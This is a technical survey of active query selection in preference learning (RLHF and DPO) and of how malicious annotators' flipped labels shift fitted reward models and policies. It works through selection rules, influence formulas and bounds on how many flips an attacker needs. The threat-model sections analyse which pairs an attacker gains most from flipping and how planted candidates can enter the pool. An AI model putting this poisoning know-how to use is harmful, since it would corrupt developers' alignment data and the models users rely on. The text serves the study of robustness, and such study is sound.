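# Active query selection and the effect of malicious labels in preference learning

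## Preference labels, active queries and malicious annotators

Preference learning trains a model from comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its scores agree with these choices. Developers use preference learning to make large language models helpful and safe, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because human labels cost money, researchers have developed active preference learning, in which an algorithm chooses the pairs that annotators see instead of drawing them at random. This reduces the number of labels needed by making each one affect the model more, but it may also increase the effect of each false label from an annotator who wants to spoil the model.

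### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from several language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and that the reader should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. The preference label records that choice without a grade or a reason. Developers collect such labels because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

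The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each response has an unseen score r. The margin m of a pair is the score of response A minus the score of response B, and the model sets

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

A margin of 0 gives each answer a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A's chance rises to 73 per cent at a margin of 1, 88 per cent at 2 and 98 per cent at 4. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can be used to estimate only differences between scores.

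A close pair is one whose predicted margin is near zero, so the model gives each answer about the same probability. A clear pair is one on which honest annotators nearly all agree. A pair can easily be both early in training, because closeness depends on the model's prediction rather than on how much the annotators agree.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, list the assumptions under which the Bradley-Terry formula fits human annotators. Each response has a true, fixed value, which each annotator perceives with some personal bias. The annotator chooses whichever response then looks better. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution, independently from pair to pair. Under these assumptions, disagreement arises by chance, from which annotator happens to receive the question.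 They do not fit an annotator who wants a particular outcome.

Their paper also contrasts reward modelling with the most familiar use of Bradley-Terry scores, the public leaderboards that rank chatbots. One leaderboard collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so the score is computed from features as r = θ·φ, where φ is a vector of numbers that a language model computes for the response (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B, by the survey's count) and θ is a vector of weights learned in training. If x is the features of A minus those of B, the margin is m = θ·x, and the task becomes ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Because all pairs share θ, an answer about one pair changes the predictions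 for others. Most pairs get only one answer, so there is usually no second annotator's answer to offset a false one.

### One loss for reward models and for DPO

Fitting the model means finding the θ that makes the collected answers most probable. Let y be +1 when the annotator chose A and −1 when the annotator chose B. Each labelled pair then adds

−log sigmoid(y·m)

to the total, which is the logistic preference loss, and training pushes that total down. On a pair with margin 2, an answer in favour of A adds 0.13 and an answer in favour of B adds 2.13. At margin 0 either answer adds 0.69. A label flip is a preference label that someone reverses on purpose. It changes the sign of y and leaves everything else in the expression alone.

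RLHF uses this loss to fit a reward model, a network that outputs the score r. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from a reference version of itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, drops the separate reward model. The derivation is short. For any given reward, the best language model under the penalty has a closed form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and divides by a constant Z that depends only on the prompt, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

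r = β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z,

with π and π_ref the probabilities that the trained and the reference model assign to the response. Two responses to the same prompt share the same Z, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other:

m = β [log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))].

Substituting this margin into the logistic preference loss gives the DPO loss. Reward modelling and DPO therefore minimise the same function of y and m, and a flipped label enters both through y. Reward modelling gets the margin from a scoring network, while DPO gets it from the language model's own probabilities.

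The two are even more alike when the policy is log-linear, as most of the theory assumes. In a log-linear policy, the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant for the prompt. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, write the DPO margin for such policies as β(θ·x − b), where b is a fixed offset from the reference model, so DPO is also logistic regression on feature differences. Training a full network changes its features as well as its weights, so results that assume a log-linear policy apply only approximately to real language models.

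### One round of an active loop

Most RLHF implementations gather labels by drawing prompts uniformly at random from a pool, generating two responses to each and sending every pair to an annotator, according to *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024).

An active loop starts from the same pool. Suppose it holds 10,000 unlabelled pairs and the developers can pay for 100 answers at a time. The current model scores each pair by the estimated usefulness of its label. Uncertainty sampling favours pairs whose predicted answer is nearest to fifty-fifty, while information-based selection favours pairs that should most reduce the uncertainty about θ; the next section covers both. Annotators label the 100 top-ranked pairs, and the developers refit the model on all the labels collected so far. The refitted model has new margins, so the ranking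 of the remaining 9,900 pairs changes before the next round. The loop stops when the money runs out or the model is accurate enough.

Versions of the loop differ. *CoAct* (2026) formally defines the pool as containing only prompts, and the current model writes several candidate responses to each before the selection rule picks pairs. The algorithm of Das and colleagues queries one pair per round, then updates the information matrix, which tracks how precisely the data determine θ in each direction. Zhao and Jun (2026) note in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that querying in batches is more realistic for large collections.

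Random sampling chooses all the pairs to be compared before anyone labels them. In active query selection, labels from one round help choose the pairs for the next, so a false label can affect the final model both as training data and by changing which pairs are selected later.

The number of queries that active selection saves depends heavily on the setting. For a simulated human–robot system, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) estimated that random selection needed 958 queries to reduce preference error to 10 per cent, while two active rules needed 563 and 413, or 41 and 57 per cent fewer. With a linear reward model, however, the error levelled off above 10 per cent under the better active rule, so the choice of queries could not make up for a model that was too simple. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*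 (2026), no method did better with active queries than with random ones once the experiments moved from synthetic to crowd-sourced answers. Comparisons of risk need to account for such cases, because users still face any extra exposure from active selection even when it saves no queries.

Das and colleagues also construct a case in which random sampling fails. In a pool of N prompts, all but one have the same feature difference, and the odd prompt's feature difference points in another direction. A random sample of T labels, with T much smaller than N, will probably miss the odd prompt, and the fitted model then ranks its two responses the wrong way round. The probability of this failure is at least 1 − 2T/N, so with 10,000 prompts and 100 labels it is at least 98 per cent. An information-based rule selects the odd prompt almost at once, because no other prompt in the pool gives information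 about that direction.

In the same construction, the odd prompt gives a clear pair, since nearly all honest annotators would give the same answer. One honest label there is more useful than a hundred elsewhere, but a false label there would also do the most harm, because the other prompts provide no evidence against it. This example is a reason to be careful with the common intuition that false labels do the most harm on close pairs.

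### What the malicious annotator can do

*RLHFPoison* (2023) already assumed that annotators might deliberately give misleading rankings, and its attack made a model's answers longer. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, by Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), most closely matches the case of an attacker inside a labelling workforce. Its attacker is an annotator who receives a prompt with two responses and can return either label but cannot change the text.

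The threat model in the following sections is that some annotators are malicious. They see the pairs the system assigns to them and can reverse their answers on any of these pairs, but they cannot edit the text or choose their assignments. Some want to make the model worse in general, and others want to push it towards a particular behaviour.

Published attacks often assume an attacker with more information or access than an ordinary annotator has. Kusaka and colleagues give their attacker the whole labelled dataset, so it can work out which flips will have the most effect. In Entezami and Naseh (2025), *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, the training software is the attacker. It searches a user's entire dataset for pairs on a chosen topic and swaps the preferred and rejected responses. The adversary in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial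 Feedback* (2024) sees each pair as the learner chooses it, along with the honest answer, before deciding whether to reverse that answer. The timing is similar in active query selection, but an ordinary annotator knows only their own opinion of a pair, not what others would have answered. With the same number of flips, an attacker with the full dataset can do at least as much as one who sees a few hundred assigned pairs, so the effect of the best attacks in the first setting is an upper bound for the second.

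Malicious annotators can also be harder to model than careless ones. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension of Bradley-Terry that multiplies the margin by a reliability factor for each annotator. A factor near zero describes someone who answers at random, and a negative factor would describe someone who reverses every answer. No single factor describes an annotator who answers honestly most of the time but lies on a few selected pairs.

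Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, distinguish label-flip attacks, which change answers within an existing dataset, from data injection, which appends new comparisons to it. Active query selection allows a variant of data injection in which an attacker adds an item, or planted candidate, to the unlabelled pool so that the selection rule will pick it. An annotator still has to label that item. Someone whose prompts end up in a company's pool might be able to plant candidates without labelling any, while a hired annotator can label candidates without planting any. An attacker who can do both is stronger than one who can do only one.

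### Flip count and flip share

Researchers state an attacker's budget either as a flip count, which is a number of labels, or as a flip share, which is a fraction of all the labels collected. The bandit adversary has a total of C flips, and the attacker against offline DPO has K. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) instead allows the attacker to corrupt up to a fraction ε of the data, including the compared items as well as the answers.

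On a dataset of fixed size N, the number of flipped labels and the share flipped are interchangeable, since K flips are a share of K/N. Yang and colleagues' defence removes the K pairs whose flips could do the most harm, and they prove that the error from removing them is at most 4βK/N. For a given β, this bound is the same for 10 flips among 1,000 labels as for 100 among 10,000.

Active selection breaks the equivalence because it is meant to reduce N. The query numbers from the robot simulation show how large the reduction is. The 20 flips and 5 per cent share below are illustrative budgets.

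| Way of choosing queries | Labels needed for 10% error | Share of labels that 20 flips make up | Flips allowed by a 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 2.1% | 48 |
| First active rule | 563 | 3.6% | 28 |
| Second active rule | 413 | 4.8% | 21 |

If the attacker can flip a fixed number of labels, the second active rule more than doubles the attacker's share of the data, even if the flipped pairs have no special importance. If the attacker can instead flip a fixed share of the labels, they get fewer than half as many flips under this rule, and any extra damage must come from which pairs they flip.

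The realistic budget depends on how the attacker gains access. An attacker with a single account and a capped number of tasks has a flip count. If one annotator in twenty is malicious and the platform assigns pairs at random, the attackers have a flip share, which stays near 5 per cent however many labels the developers buy. The distinction also disappears if the developers spend the saving on more labels, because an attacker with 20 flips can then corrupt the same 2.1 per cent of 958 answers under active selection as under random sampling.

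## How selection rules choose which comparisons to ask about

A malicious annotator can flip labels only on the pairs that the selection rule selects. Most rules score the unlabelled pairs and select the highest-scoring ones, but different rules can favour opposite kinds of pair. Uncertainty sampling selects the pairs with margins nearest zero, while one rule designed for DPO favours the pairs with the largest margins.

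### Uncertainty sampling and the weight p(1−p)

Uncertainty sampling picks the pair with the smallest |m|. Some versions use the entropy of the predicted answer instead,

h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p),

where p is the predicted probability that response A wins. Entropy is highest at p = 0.5 and falls steadily as |m| grows, so with only two possible answers both versions rank the pairs identically.

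The statistical argument for asking about close pairs comes from the logistic preference loss. Its second derivative with respect to the margin is p(1−p), where p is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A, and it is the same whichever answer the annotator gives. This curvature measures how much information one label provides about the margin. It equals 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.02 at p = 0.98. By this measure alone, about 13 labels at p = 0.98 provide as much information as one label at p = 0.5. When nearly every annotator would choose A, one more vote for A provides little evidence about whether the true margin is 3 or 5.

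The ratio of 13 to 1 reflects only p(1−p). A label adds p(1−p)xxᵀ to the information matrix H, so its value also depends on the feature difference x, which uncertainty sampling uses only through the margin. For example, two copies of the same response have a feature difference of zero and therefore a margin of zero, so uncertainty sampling ranks the pair at the top, but a label on it adds nothing to H.

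### Telling ignorance from a toss-up

A predicted probability of 0.5 can mean that the model has too little data about a pair, or that the two responses are equally good. More labels help only in the first case. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, trace the confusion between these cases to maximum entropy sampling. Statisticians proposed this rule for regression problems in which measurement noise is the same everywhere, so the noise cannot affect how the rule ranks possible queries. In classification the noise varies from point to point, and the rule can keep querying points near the decision boundary or in noisy regions.

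Their alternative is Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). It needs a posterior, meaning a probability distribution over the parameter vectors θ that fit the labels so far. Each θ gives its own probability p_θ for a pair, and the score is

h(average of p_θ) − average of h(p_θ).

Suppose every plausible θ gives a pair a probability of 0.5. The average prediction and each individual prediction then have an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is 0. Suppose that for another pair, half of the plausible values of θ give 0.9 and the other half give 0.1. The average is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the score is 0.53. Uncertainty sampling on the average prediction would rank these two pairs equally.

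The score is also the expected reduction in the entropy of θ after one more answer. Computing that reduction directly would require updating the posterior for every candidate pair and each possible answer, but the formula above needs only one posterior. Developers who cannot compute a posterior for a large network can train several reward models and use the spread of their predictions as a substitute.

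Houlsby and colleagues extend the method to preferences by noting that the probability of each answer depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. They approximate the posterior for that difference by a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and replace the sigmoid with the cumulative normal curve Φ. The score becomes

h(Φ(μ / √(σ² + 1))) − C exp(−μ² / (2(σ² + C²))) / √(σ² + C²),

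with h in bits and C = √(π ln 2 / 2), about 1.04. A pair with μ = 0 and σ² = 1 scores 0.28. A pair with μ = 2 scores 0.38 if its variance is 4, so BALD selects it ahead of the closer pair. With equal variances, the closer pair would score higher.

### D-optimal design and leverage

D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments, chooses the queries that maximize the determinant of the information matrix, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible values for θ. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses this criterion to choose both which conversation to label and which annotator should label it.

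For a single extra answer, the determinant changes in a simple way:

det(H + p(1−p) x xᵀ) = det(H) × (1 + p(1−p) xᵀH⁻¹x).

The last factor contains the leverage, xᵀH⁻¹x, which is large when the labels so far give little information about the direction of x. A rule that takes the best single step therefore picks the pair with the largest product of p(1−p) and leverage. When leverage is small and the posterior is roughly normal with covariance H⁻¹, the BALD score is approximately proportional to this product, so the two rules rank pairs in nearly the same order.

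To simplify the problem, many designs leave out p(1−p) and treat preferences as if they followed a linear model. H then becomes the plain covariance matrix V, the sum of x xᵀ over labelled pairs plus regularisation, and the best single step is the pair with the largest leverage under V. Nyarko (2019) explains in *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* that the Bradley-Terry information matrix reduces to the linear one if all choices are equally likely. Every p(1−p) is then 0.25, and a common factor does not affect which design is best. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that when choices are not equally likely, designs based on the unweighted sum have no guarantee of being optimal.

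Nyarko's designs determine the queries from features alone, so a researcher can draw up the whole questionnaire before anyone answers it. They apply to surveys in which people compare two products described by several two-level attributes. To estimate the separate effect of each attribute, the two products in each pair should differ in every attribute shown. To estimate how attributes interact two at a time, the products should differ in about half of them.

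Das and colleagues' Active Preference Optimization (APO) also uses leverage. For each prompt, its theoretical version finds the two responses with the largest value of √(xᵀH⁻¹x), then queries the prompt for which this value is largest. The score omits the candidate pair's own p(1−p), although H includes the weights of the pairs already labelled.

### Four pairs under different rules

An example with a small pool of comparisons shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a reward model has two features with current weights θ = (1, 2), and the labels so far give a diagonal information matrix with entries 20 and 2. The labels therefore provide ten times as much information about the first feature as about the second.

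| Pair | Feature difference x | Margin m | p | p(1−p) | Leverage | p(1−p) × leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.044 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| 4 | (2, 1) | 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.700 | 0.012 |

Uncertainty sampling picks pair 1, whose margin is zero. Pair 4 has the largest leverage and the most predictable answer. The D-optimal step, with its weight included, picks pair 3, which gives more information than pair 1 about the poorly measured second feature and has a less predictable answer than pair 4.

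APO's theoretical rule would pick pair 4 and keep picking it for a long time. One label on pair 4 adds just 0.018 x xᵀ to H, so the pair's leverage hardly falls. If θ stayed fixed and the rule could repeat a pair, annotators would have to answer pair 4 about 113 times before its leverage fell to that of pair 3. If each answer instead added the full x xᵀ, as it does in V, this would take 2 answers. In practice the answers would change θ, and a pool without repeats would force the rule to choose another pair, but the example shows why weighting the matrix can push queries towards clear pairs.

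Zhao and Jun analyse a simpler case in which each pair tests its own separate feature. One pair has a true margin close to zero, and the others have true margins of 1. APO next queries the pair with the smallest product of p(1−p) and number of labels so far. The nearly tied pair has the largest p(1−p), so each of the other pairs ends up with about 1.3 times as many labels. An information-based rule can thus give close pairs slightly fewer labels than clear ones, whereas uncertainty sampling favours close pairs.

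### Subtracting the margin from the uncertainty

Zhao and Jun's objection to the classical designs is that they measure how uncertain a margin is without checking whether its sign is in doubt. If a confidence interval for a margin runs from 1 to 9, it is wide, but response A is almost certainly better. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 is narrow and still leaves the better response unknown. Their greedy rule gives each pair the score

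c √(xᵀH⁻¹x) − |m|,

where the first term is the half-width of the confidence interval. The multiplier c grows with the level of confidence required and, slowly, with the number of distinct pairs already queried. The score is the distance by which the interval must shrink before it no longer contains zero. It turns negative once the sign is settled, and the rule then stops choosing that pair as long as any other pair still has a positive score. The formula thus joins the leverage term of G- and D-optimal design, which look only at the width of the intervals, to the preference of uncertainty sampling for small margins.

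The balance between the two terms depends on c. In the four-pair pool, c = 3 gives pair 1 a score of 1.25, pair 3 a score of 0.12, and pairs 2 and 4 scores below zero, so the rule picks pair 1, as uncertainty sampling does. At c = 8 the intervals are wider and pair 3 scores 3.66 against 3.35 for pair 1, so the rule picks pair 3, as the weighted D-optimal step does.

Zhao and Jun also propose a more elaborate method that plans queries in rounds. If the true θ were known, the ideal plan would divide the queries to minimise the largest ratio of √(xᵀH⁻¹x) to |m| across the pool. Because θ is unknown, the method starts with a warm-up that spreads queries by a G-optimal design, which minimises the largest prediction variance. Each later round uses the latest estimate and drops every pair whose |m| exceeds a threshold that halves each round. In the last phase, annotators answer all the queries from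 these rounds again, and the final model uses only the new answers. This requires many extra answers, but the method's confidence bound is valid only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the answers used in the final fit.

### Gradients in place of features

The formulas with leverage assume that each response has a fixed list of features. A language model under DPO has no such list, because training changes the whole network. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, use gradients instead. The gradient of a response's implicit DPO reward shows how that reward would change if each parameter of the model moved slightly. Subtracting the gradient of one response from that of the other gives a vector g, which takes the place of x. The rule picks the pair with the largest

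√(gᵀV⁻¹g),

where V is the sum of g gᵀ over the pairs already selected. If the reward were linear in fixed features, its gradient would be the features themselves and the rule would be the same as picking the largest leverage under V. A pair scores highly when training on it would push the parameters in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. Its margin does not enter the score, so annotators may receive close or clear pairs.

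The theoretical support is an upper bound on the error in the estimated reward difference. Lin and colleagues derive it for very wide, fully connected networks and argue that it extends to the transformers they train. A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so they compute gradients only for a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA) and then compress them by random projection to a fixed size, for example 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to length 1, because longer texts tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short responses.

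When a rule selects pairs in batches, near-duplicates could fill a batch because they have nearly the same score. ActiveDPO updates V after each pick within the batch, which immediately lowers the scores of similar pairs. The practical version of APO computes its scores once at the start of a batch and takes the top ones, so it doesn't lower the scores of similar pairs until the next round.

### Two-stage rules that end with the largest margins

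Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, first filter prompts and then pairs. For each prompt in a random batch they estimate the entropy of the language model's output, by sampling N responses and averaging their negative log-probabilities:

−(1/N) × Σ log π(response | prompt).

This entropy is high when the model could write many different responses to a prompt. It differs from h(p), which measures doubt about which of two given responses an annotator will prefer. The rule keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, generates a pair of responses for each, and selects the pairs with the largest |m|, where m is the margin from the implicit DPO reward.

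The second stage is therefore the opposite of uncertainty sampling, and in the four-pair pool it would pick pair 4. This choice is based on the DPO gradient, which weights each labelled pair by one minus the probability the model gave to the annotator's answer. At a margin of 4, an answer that contradicts the model has a weight of 0.98 and an answer that agrees has a weight of 0.02. At a margin of 0, either answer has a weight of 0.5. Large margins therefore produce large corrections when the model is confidently wrong, which Muldrew and colleagues expect to happen often early in fine-tuning. They choose high-entropy prompts first because they expect the implicit reward to be wrong more often there. The method depends on the model being wrong more often than its own probabilities imply. If answers followed those probabilities, the average weight would be 2p(1−p), where p is the probability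 the model gives to its preferred answer, or about 0.04 at a margin of 4. An answer that contradicts the model also gets the same weight whether it is honest or false.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two stages and calls the method uncertainty-based. That describes how the method chooses prompts, but not how it chooses pairs. A reader who takes "uncertainty-based" to mean that the method chooses close pairs would get its exposure to malicious labels backwards.

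### Rules that depend on past answers

These rules differ in whether a past answer can change the next query, which matters to an attacker. A label-dependent rule allows this because its score includes the current θ or something computed from it. A label-independent rule uses only the features of the pairs and the record of which pairs annotators have labelled.

| Rule | Where past answers enter the selection |
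|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | The margin |
| BALD | The posterior over θ |
| D-optimal step with weights | The candidate's p(1−p) and the weights in H |
| APO, theoretical version | The weights in H |
| Zhao and Jun's greedy rule | The margin and the weights in H |
| ActiveDPO | The gradients and the newly generated responses |
| Two-stage rule | The entropy, the margin and the newly generated responses |
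| APO, practical version | Nowhere, if the features and the pool stay fixed |

Selection rules differ in how strongly their choices depend on earlier answers. In the four-pair pool, if earlier answers had led to θ = (1, 0) instead of (1, 2), pair 3 would have a margin of zero and uncertainty sampling would switch to it. The theoretical version of APO depends less on earlier answers, because a change in θ affects its scores only through the weights of pairs already labelled. Pair 4 would still have the largest leverage under V, because neither V nor x contains θ.

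The practical version of APO uses V because it takes less computation to update than H. Das and colleagues say their theoretical guarantee still holds with V. Their proof relies on H never being smaller than V/κ, where κ is the largest value that 1/(p(1−p)) can take. For margins of up to 4, κ is about 57, so the guarantee can hold even though V and H rank the pairs in a pool quite differently.

This version is label-independent only if the labels do not affect its features. In the algorithm, the features come from a fixed encoder, and training updates only θ. Das and colleagues note that developers can compute and store every feature difference in advance. In their film-review experiment, the features came from a GPT-2 model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. If the pool were also fixed, the developers could list every query before annotation began. A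 flipped label would still enter the training data, but it could not change which pairs came next.

The same formula becomes label-dependent if preference training changes the encoder and developers recompute the features between rounds. In ActiveDPO, for example, V has no p(1−p) weights, but the gradients come from the latest model, which past answers have shaped. ActiveDPO and the two-stage rule also generate new responses from the latest model in every round. If APO's practical version did the same, its choices would depend on past answers even with a fixed encoder, because those answers would influence the text of the pairs in the pool.

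## What one flipped label does to the fitted model

After a malicious annotator reverses an answer, the developers refit the model on all the labels, including the false one. The size of the resulting error depends on the flipped pair's feature difference x and on how much information the other labels provide about the direction of x. It depends much less on the margin, which the common intuition about close pairs emphasises.

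### The shift in the gradient

Training ends when the gradients of all the labelled pairs and the regularisation term sum to zero. Under the logistic preference loss, a pair contributes −(1−p)x to that sum if the annotator chose A and px if the annotator chose B, where p is the predicted probability that A wins. Reversing an answer from A to B therefore adds px + (1−p)x = x to the sum, whatever the value of p.

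| Margin | Gradient with the honest answer A | Gradient with the false answer B | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50x | +0.50x | x |
| 2 | −0.12x | +0.88x | x |
| 4 | −0.02x | +0.98x | x |

Flipping one label shifts the gradient of the loss by yx, where y = ±1 is the honest answer. In DPO the shift is βyx, because the margin carries the factor β. Yang and colleagues prove in their paper on poisoning attacks that in log-linear DPO this shift is the same at every value of θ, so an attacker who knows the features can compute it before training begins. Yang and colleagues later used its length, β‖x‖, to score how much harm flipping each pair's label could do. That score does not depend on the margin.

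The table also shows why the margin cancels out of a flip's effect on the gradient. On a close pair, the honest answer has a weight of 0.5 in the gradient, and the false answer has the same weight in the opposite direction. On a clear pair, the model already predicted the honest answer, so removing it changes little, but the false answer has a weight of almost 1. An attacker who adds a false comparison without removing an honest one gets only the false answer's effect. For the same x, the added comparison shifts the gradient about twice as much at a margin of 4 as at a margin of 0.

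### From the gradient to the parameters

Before the flip, the gradient at the fitted θ is zero. After it, the gradient at the same point is yx. Near the fitted θ the loss is approximately quadratic, with the information matrix H as its curvature, so moving the parameters by Δθ changes the gradient by HΔθ. The new minimum is where these two changes cancel:

HΔθ + yx = 0, so Δθ = −yH⁻¹x.

Flipping the label changes the pair's margin by x·Δθ = −y xᵀH⁻¹x, which is the pair's leverage multiplied by −y. It changes the margin of any other pair, with feature difference z, by −y zᵀH⁻¹x.

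*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) derives the same kind of formula for chatbot leaderboards. Adding a vote moves the scores by rH⁻¹x and removing one moves them by −rH⁻¹x, where r is the answer, coded as 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability of a 1. Additions and removals also change H, so the paper corrects the step for the change in curvature. A flip needs no such correction because the vote's contribution to H, p(1−p)xxᵀ, is the same for both answers.

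The four-pair pool from the previous section had θ = (1, 2) and a diagonal H with entries 20 and 2. Suppose annotators have already labelled these pairs, H includes their labels, and every honest answer was A. The table shows how flipping one label changes all four margins.

| Flipped pair | Its margin before the flip | Change in pair 1 | Change in pair 2 | Change in pair 3 | Change in pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
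| 1 | 0 | −0.175 | −0.05 | +0.25 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | +0.15 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.70 |

Flipping the label on pair 4, the clearest pair, changes that pair's margin four times as much as flipping the label on pair 1 changes pair 1's margin. Flipping pair 2 causes the smallest changes. Pair 2 is closer than pairs 3 and 4, but it lies in a direction that the other labels already measure well. Flipping pair 1, the close pair, affects pair 3 more than pair 1 itself.

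The ranking changes if we measure the effect on predicted probability instead of margin. A small change in margin changes the probability by p(1−p) times as much, which gives 0.044, 0.010, 0.052 and 0.012 for the four pairs' own predictions. Pair 3 comes first and the close pair second. The weighted D-optimal step uses these same numbers as scores, so it queries the pair whose own prediction would change most if the answer were false.

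A simple case shows how accurate the approximate formula is. Suppose 100 labels all concern the same feature difference, x = 1, and the model is fitted without regularisation. The fitted margin is then the logarithm of the ratio of A answers to B answers.

| Answers for A, before and after one flip | Exact change in margin | Change by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50 → 49 | −0.040 | −0.040 |
| 90 → 89 | −0.106 | −0.111 |
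| 98 → 97 | −0.416 | −0.510 |

The predicted probability falls by exactly one percentage point in every row, but the margin falls ten times as much in the last row as in the first. The formula overstates the change when the labels are very one-sided. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also warn that influence estimates are local and may become less accurate when an attacker changes many labels.

### How many flips an attacker needs

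An attacker with a particular target wants training to end at some chosen parameter vector θ†. With honest labels, the gradient at θ† is some non-zero vector g†, and the attacker has to find flips whose shifts add up to −g†. Yang and colleagues assume that each response's feature vector has length at most 1. The difference between two such vectors has length at most 2, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, and the attacker needs at least

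‖g†‖ / (2β)

flips. If the attacker accepts a remaining gradient of length ε, the minimum is (‖g†‖ − ε)/(2β). With β = 1 and a gradient of length 40, no attack with fewer than 20 flips can reach the target exactly. A smaller β makes each flip weaker, but it also reduces the honest labels' contribution to g†, so halving β does not simply double the minimum.

The bound assumes that all the shifts are as long as possible and point the same way. Yang and colleagues prove a second limit that accounts for their directions. If B is the length of the longest shift and μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between the shifts of any two pairs, K flips can produce a total shift of at most

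B √(K + μK(K−1)).

In a random subset of 401 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of Reddit preferences, μ was 0.81. In a subset of the same size chosen to avoid similar pairs, it was 0.26. Ten flips can therefore shift the fitted model by a total of at most 9.1B in the first subset and 5.8B in the second. Selection rules that avoid near-duplicates should lower this limit, but two very similar pairs anywhere in the data are enough to raise μ.

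In one experiment, Yang and colleagues flipped 7 labels among 50 pairs. Retraining on the altered labels gave a policy whose probabilities differed from the clean policy's by a total of about 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 2. They had built the attack's target by flipping seven randomly chosen labels, so the test shows how well their algorithms can recover a feasible attack, not whether an attacker could reach any target with seven flips.

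### When training changes the features

The shift is constant only if the features are. For a general differentiable policy, Yang and colleagues show that a flip shifts the DPO gradient by

βy [∇log π(A) − ∇log π(B)],

where the gradients are taken with respect to the model's parameters. This expression is exact, but its value changes as θ changes, so the same false label can push the parameters in different directions at different stages of training. The reward-modelling version replaces the log-probabilities with reward scores, and the shift is constant only when the reward is linear in fixed features.

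The guarantees are weaker for real language models. An attacker can still make the gradient zero at the target parameters θ†, but the loss may have several points with zero gradient, and training may stop at a different one. With a separate reward model, the false label changes the rewards first, and its effect on the final policy depends on the reinforcement learning stage.

Researchers nonetheless use H⁻¹x-type estimates, known as influence functions, on large reward models. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a way to reduce the computation enough to make them practical for such models. Human annotators checked 100 labels that the method had flagged and found 47 wrong. This suggests that the estimates are useful beyond the linear case, but the experiment did not test how accurately they predict the movement caused by one flip.

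### Do flips on close pairs do the most harm?

The gradient shift from a flipped label does not depend on the pair's margin, and the margin affects the parameter movement only through H. For a given x, close pairs add the most to H, so one flip moves the parameters less when the dataset is full of close pairs. The derivation therefore gives little support for the intuition that a false vote matters most on a close pair because a single vote can decide it.

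An attacker's answers also change fewer labels on pairs that divide honest annotators. Suppose the attacker always chooses B. If honest annotators split evenly, an honest answer would have been B half the time, so the attack changes the label only half the time. If 90 per cent of honest annotators choose A, it changes the label 90 per cent of the time. If the two pairs have equal leverage, the expected movement in the fitted model is 1.8 times as large for the second pair.

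Attackers who reverse their own honest opinion achieve even less on an evenly split pair. Their opinion there is effectively a coin toss, and reversing it leaves the odds at 50–50, so the expected effect is zero. On the 90–10 pair, the expected effect is 0.8 of a full flip, because the attacker's chance of answering A falls from 90 to 10 per cent.

These figures depend on the split among honest annotators, which the model's margin may predict poorly. Early in training, the margin can be zero on a pair that annotators would judge 90 to 10. A malicious answer there has nearly its full effect, even though the model predicts a tie. BALD favours such pairs over true ties, so in a pool with many ties a malicious annotator would waste fewer answers under BALD than under uncertainty sampling.

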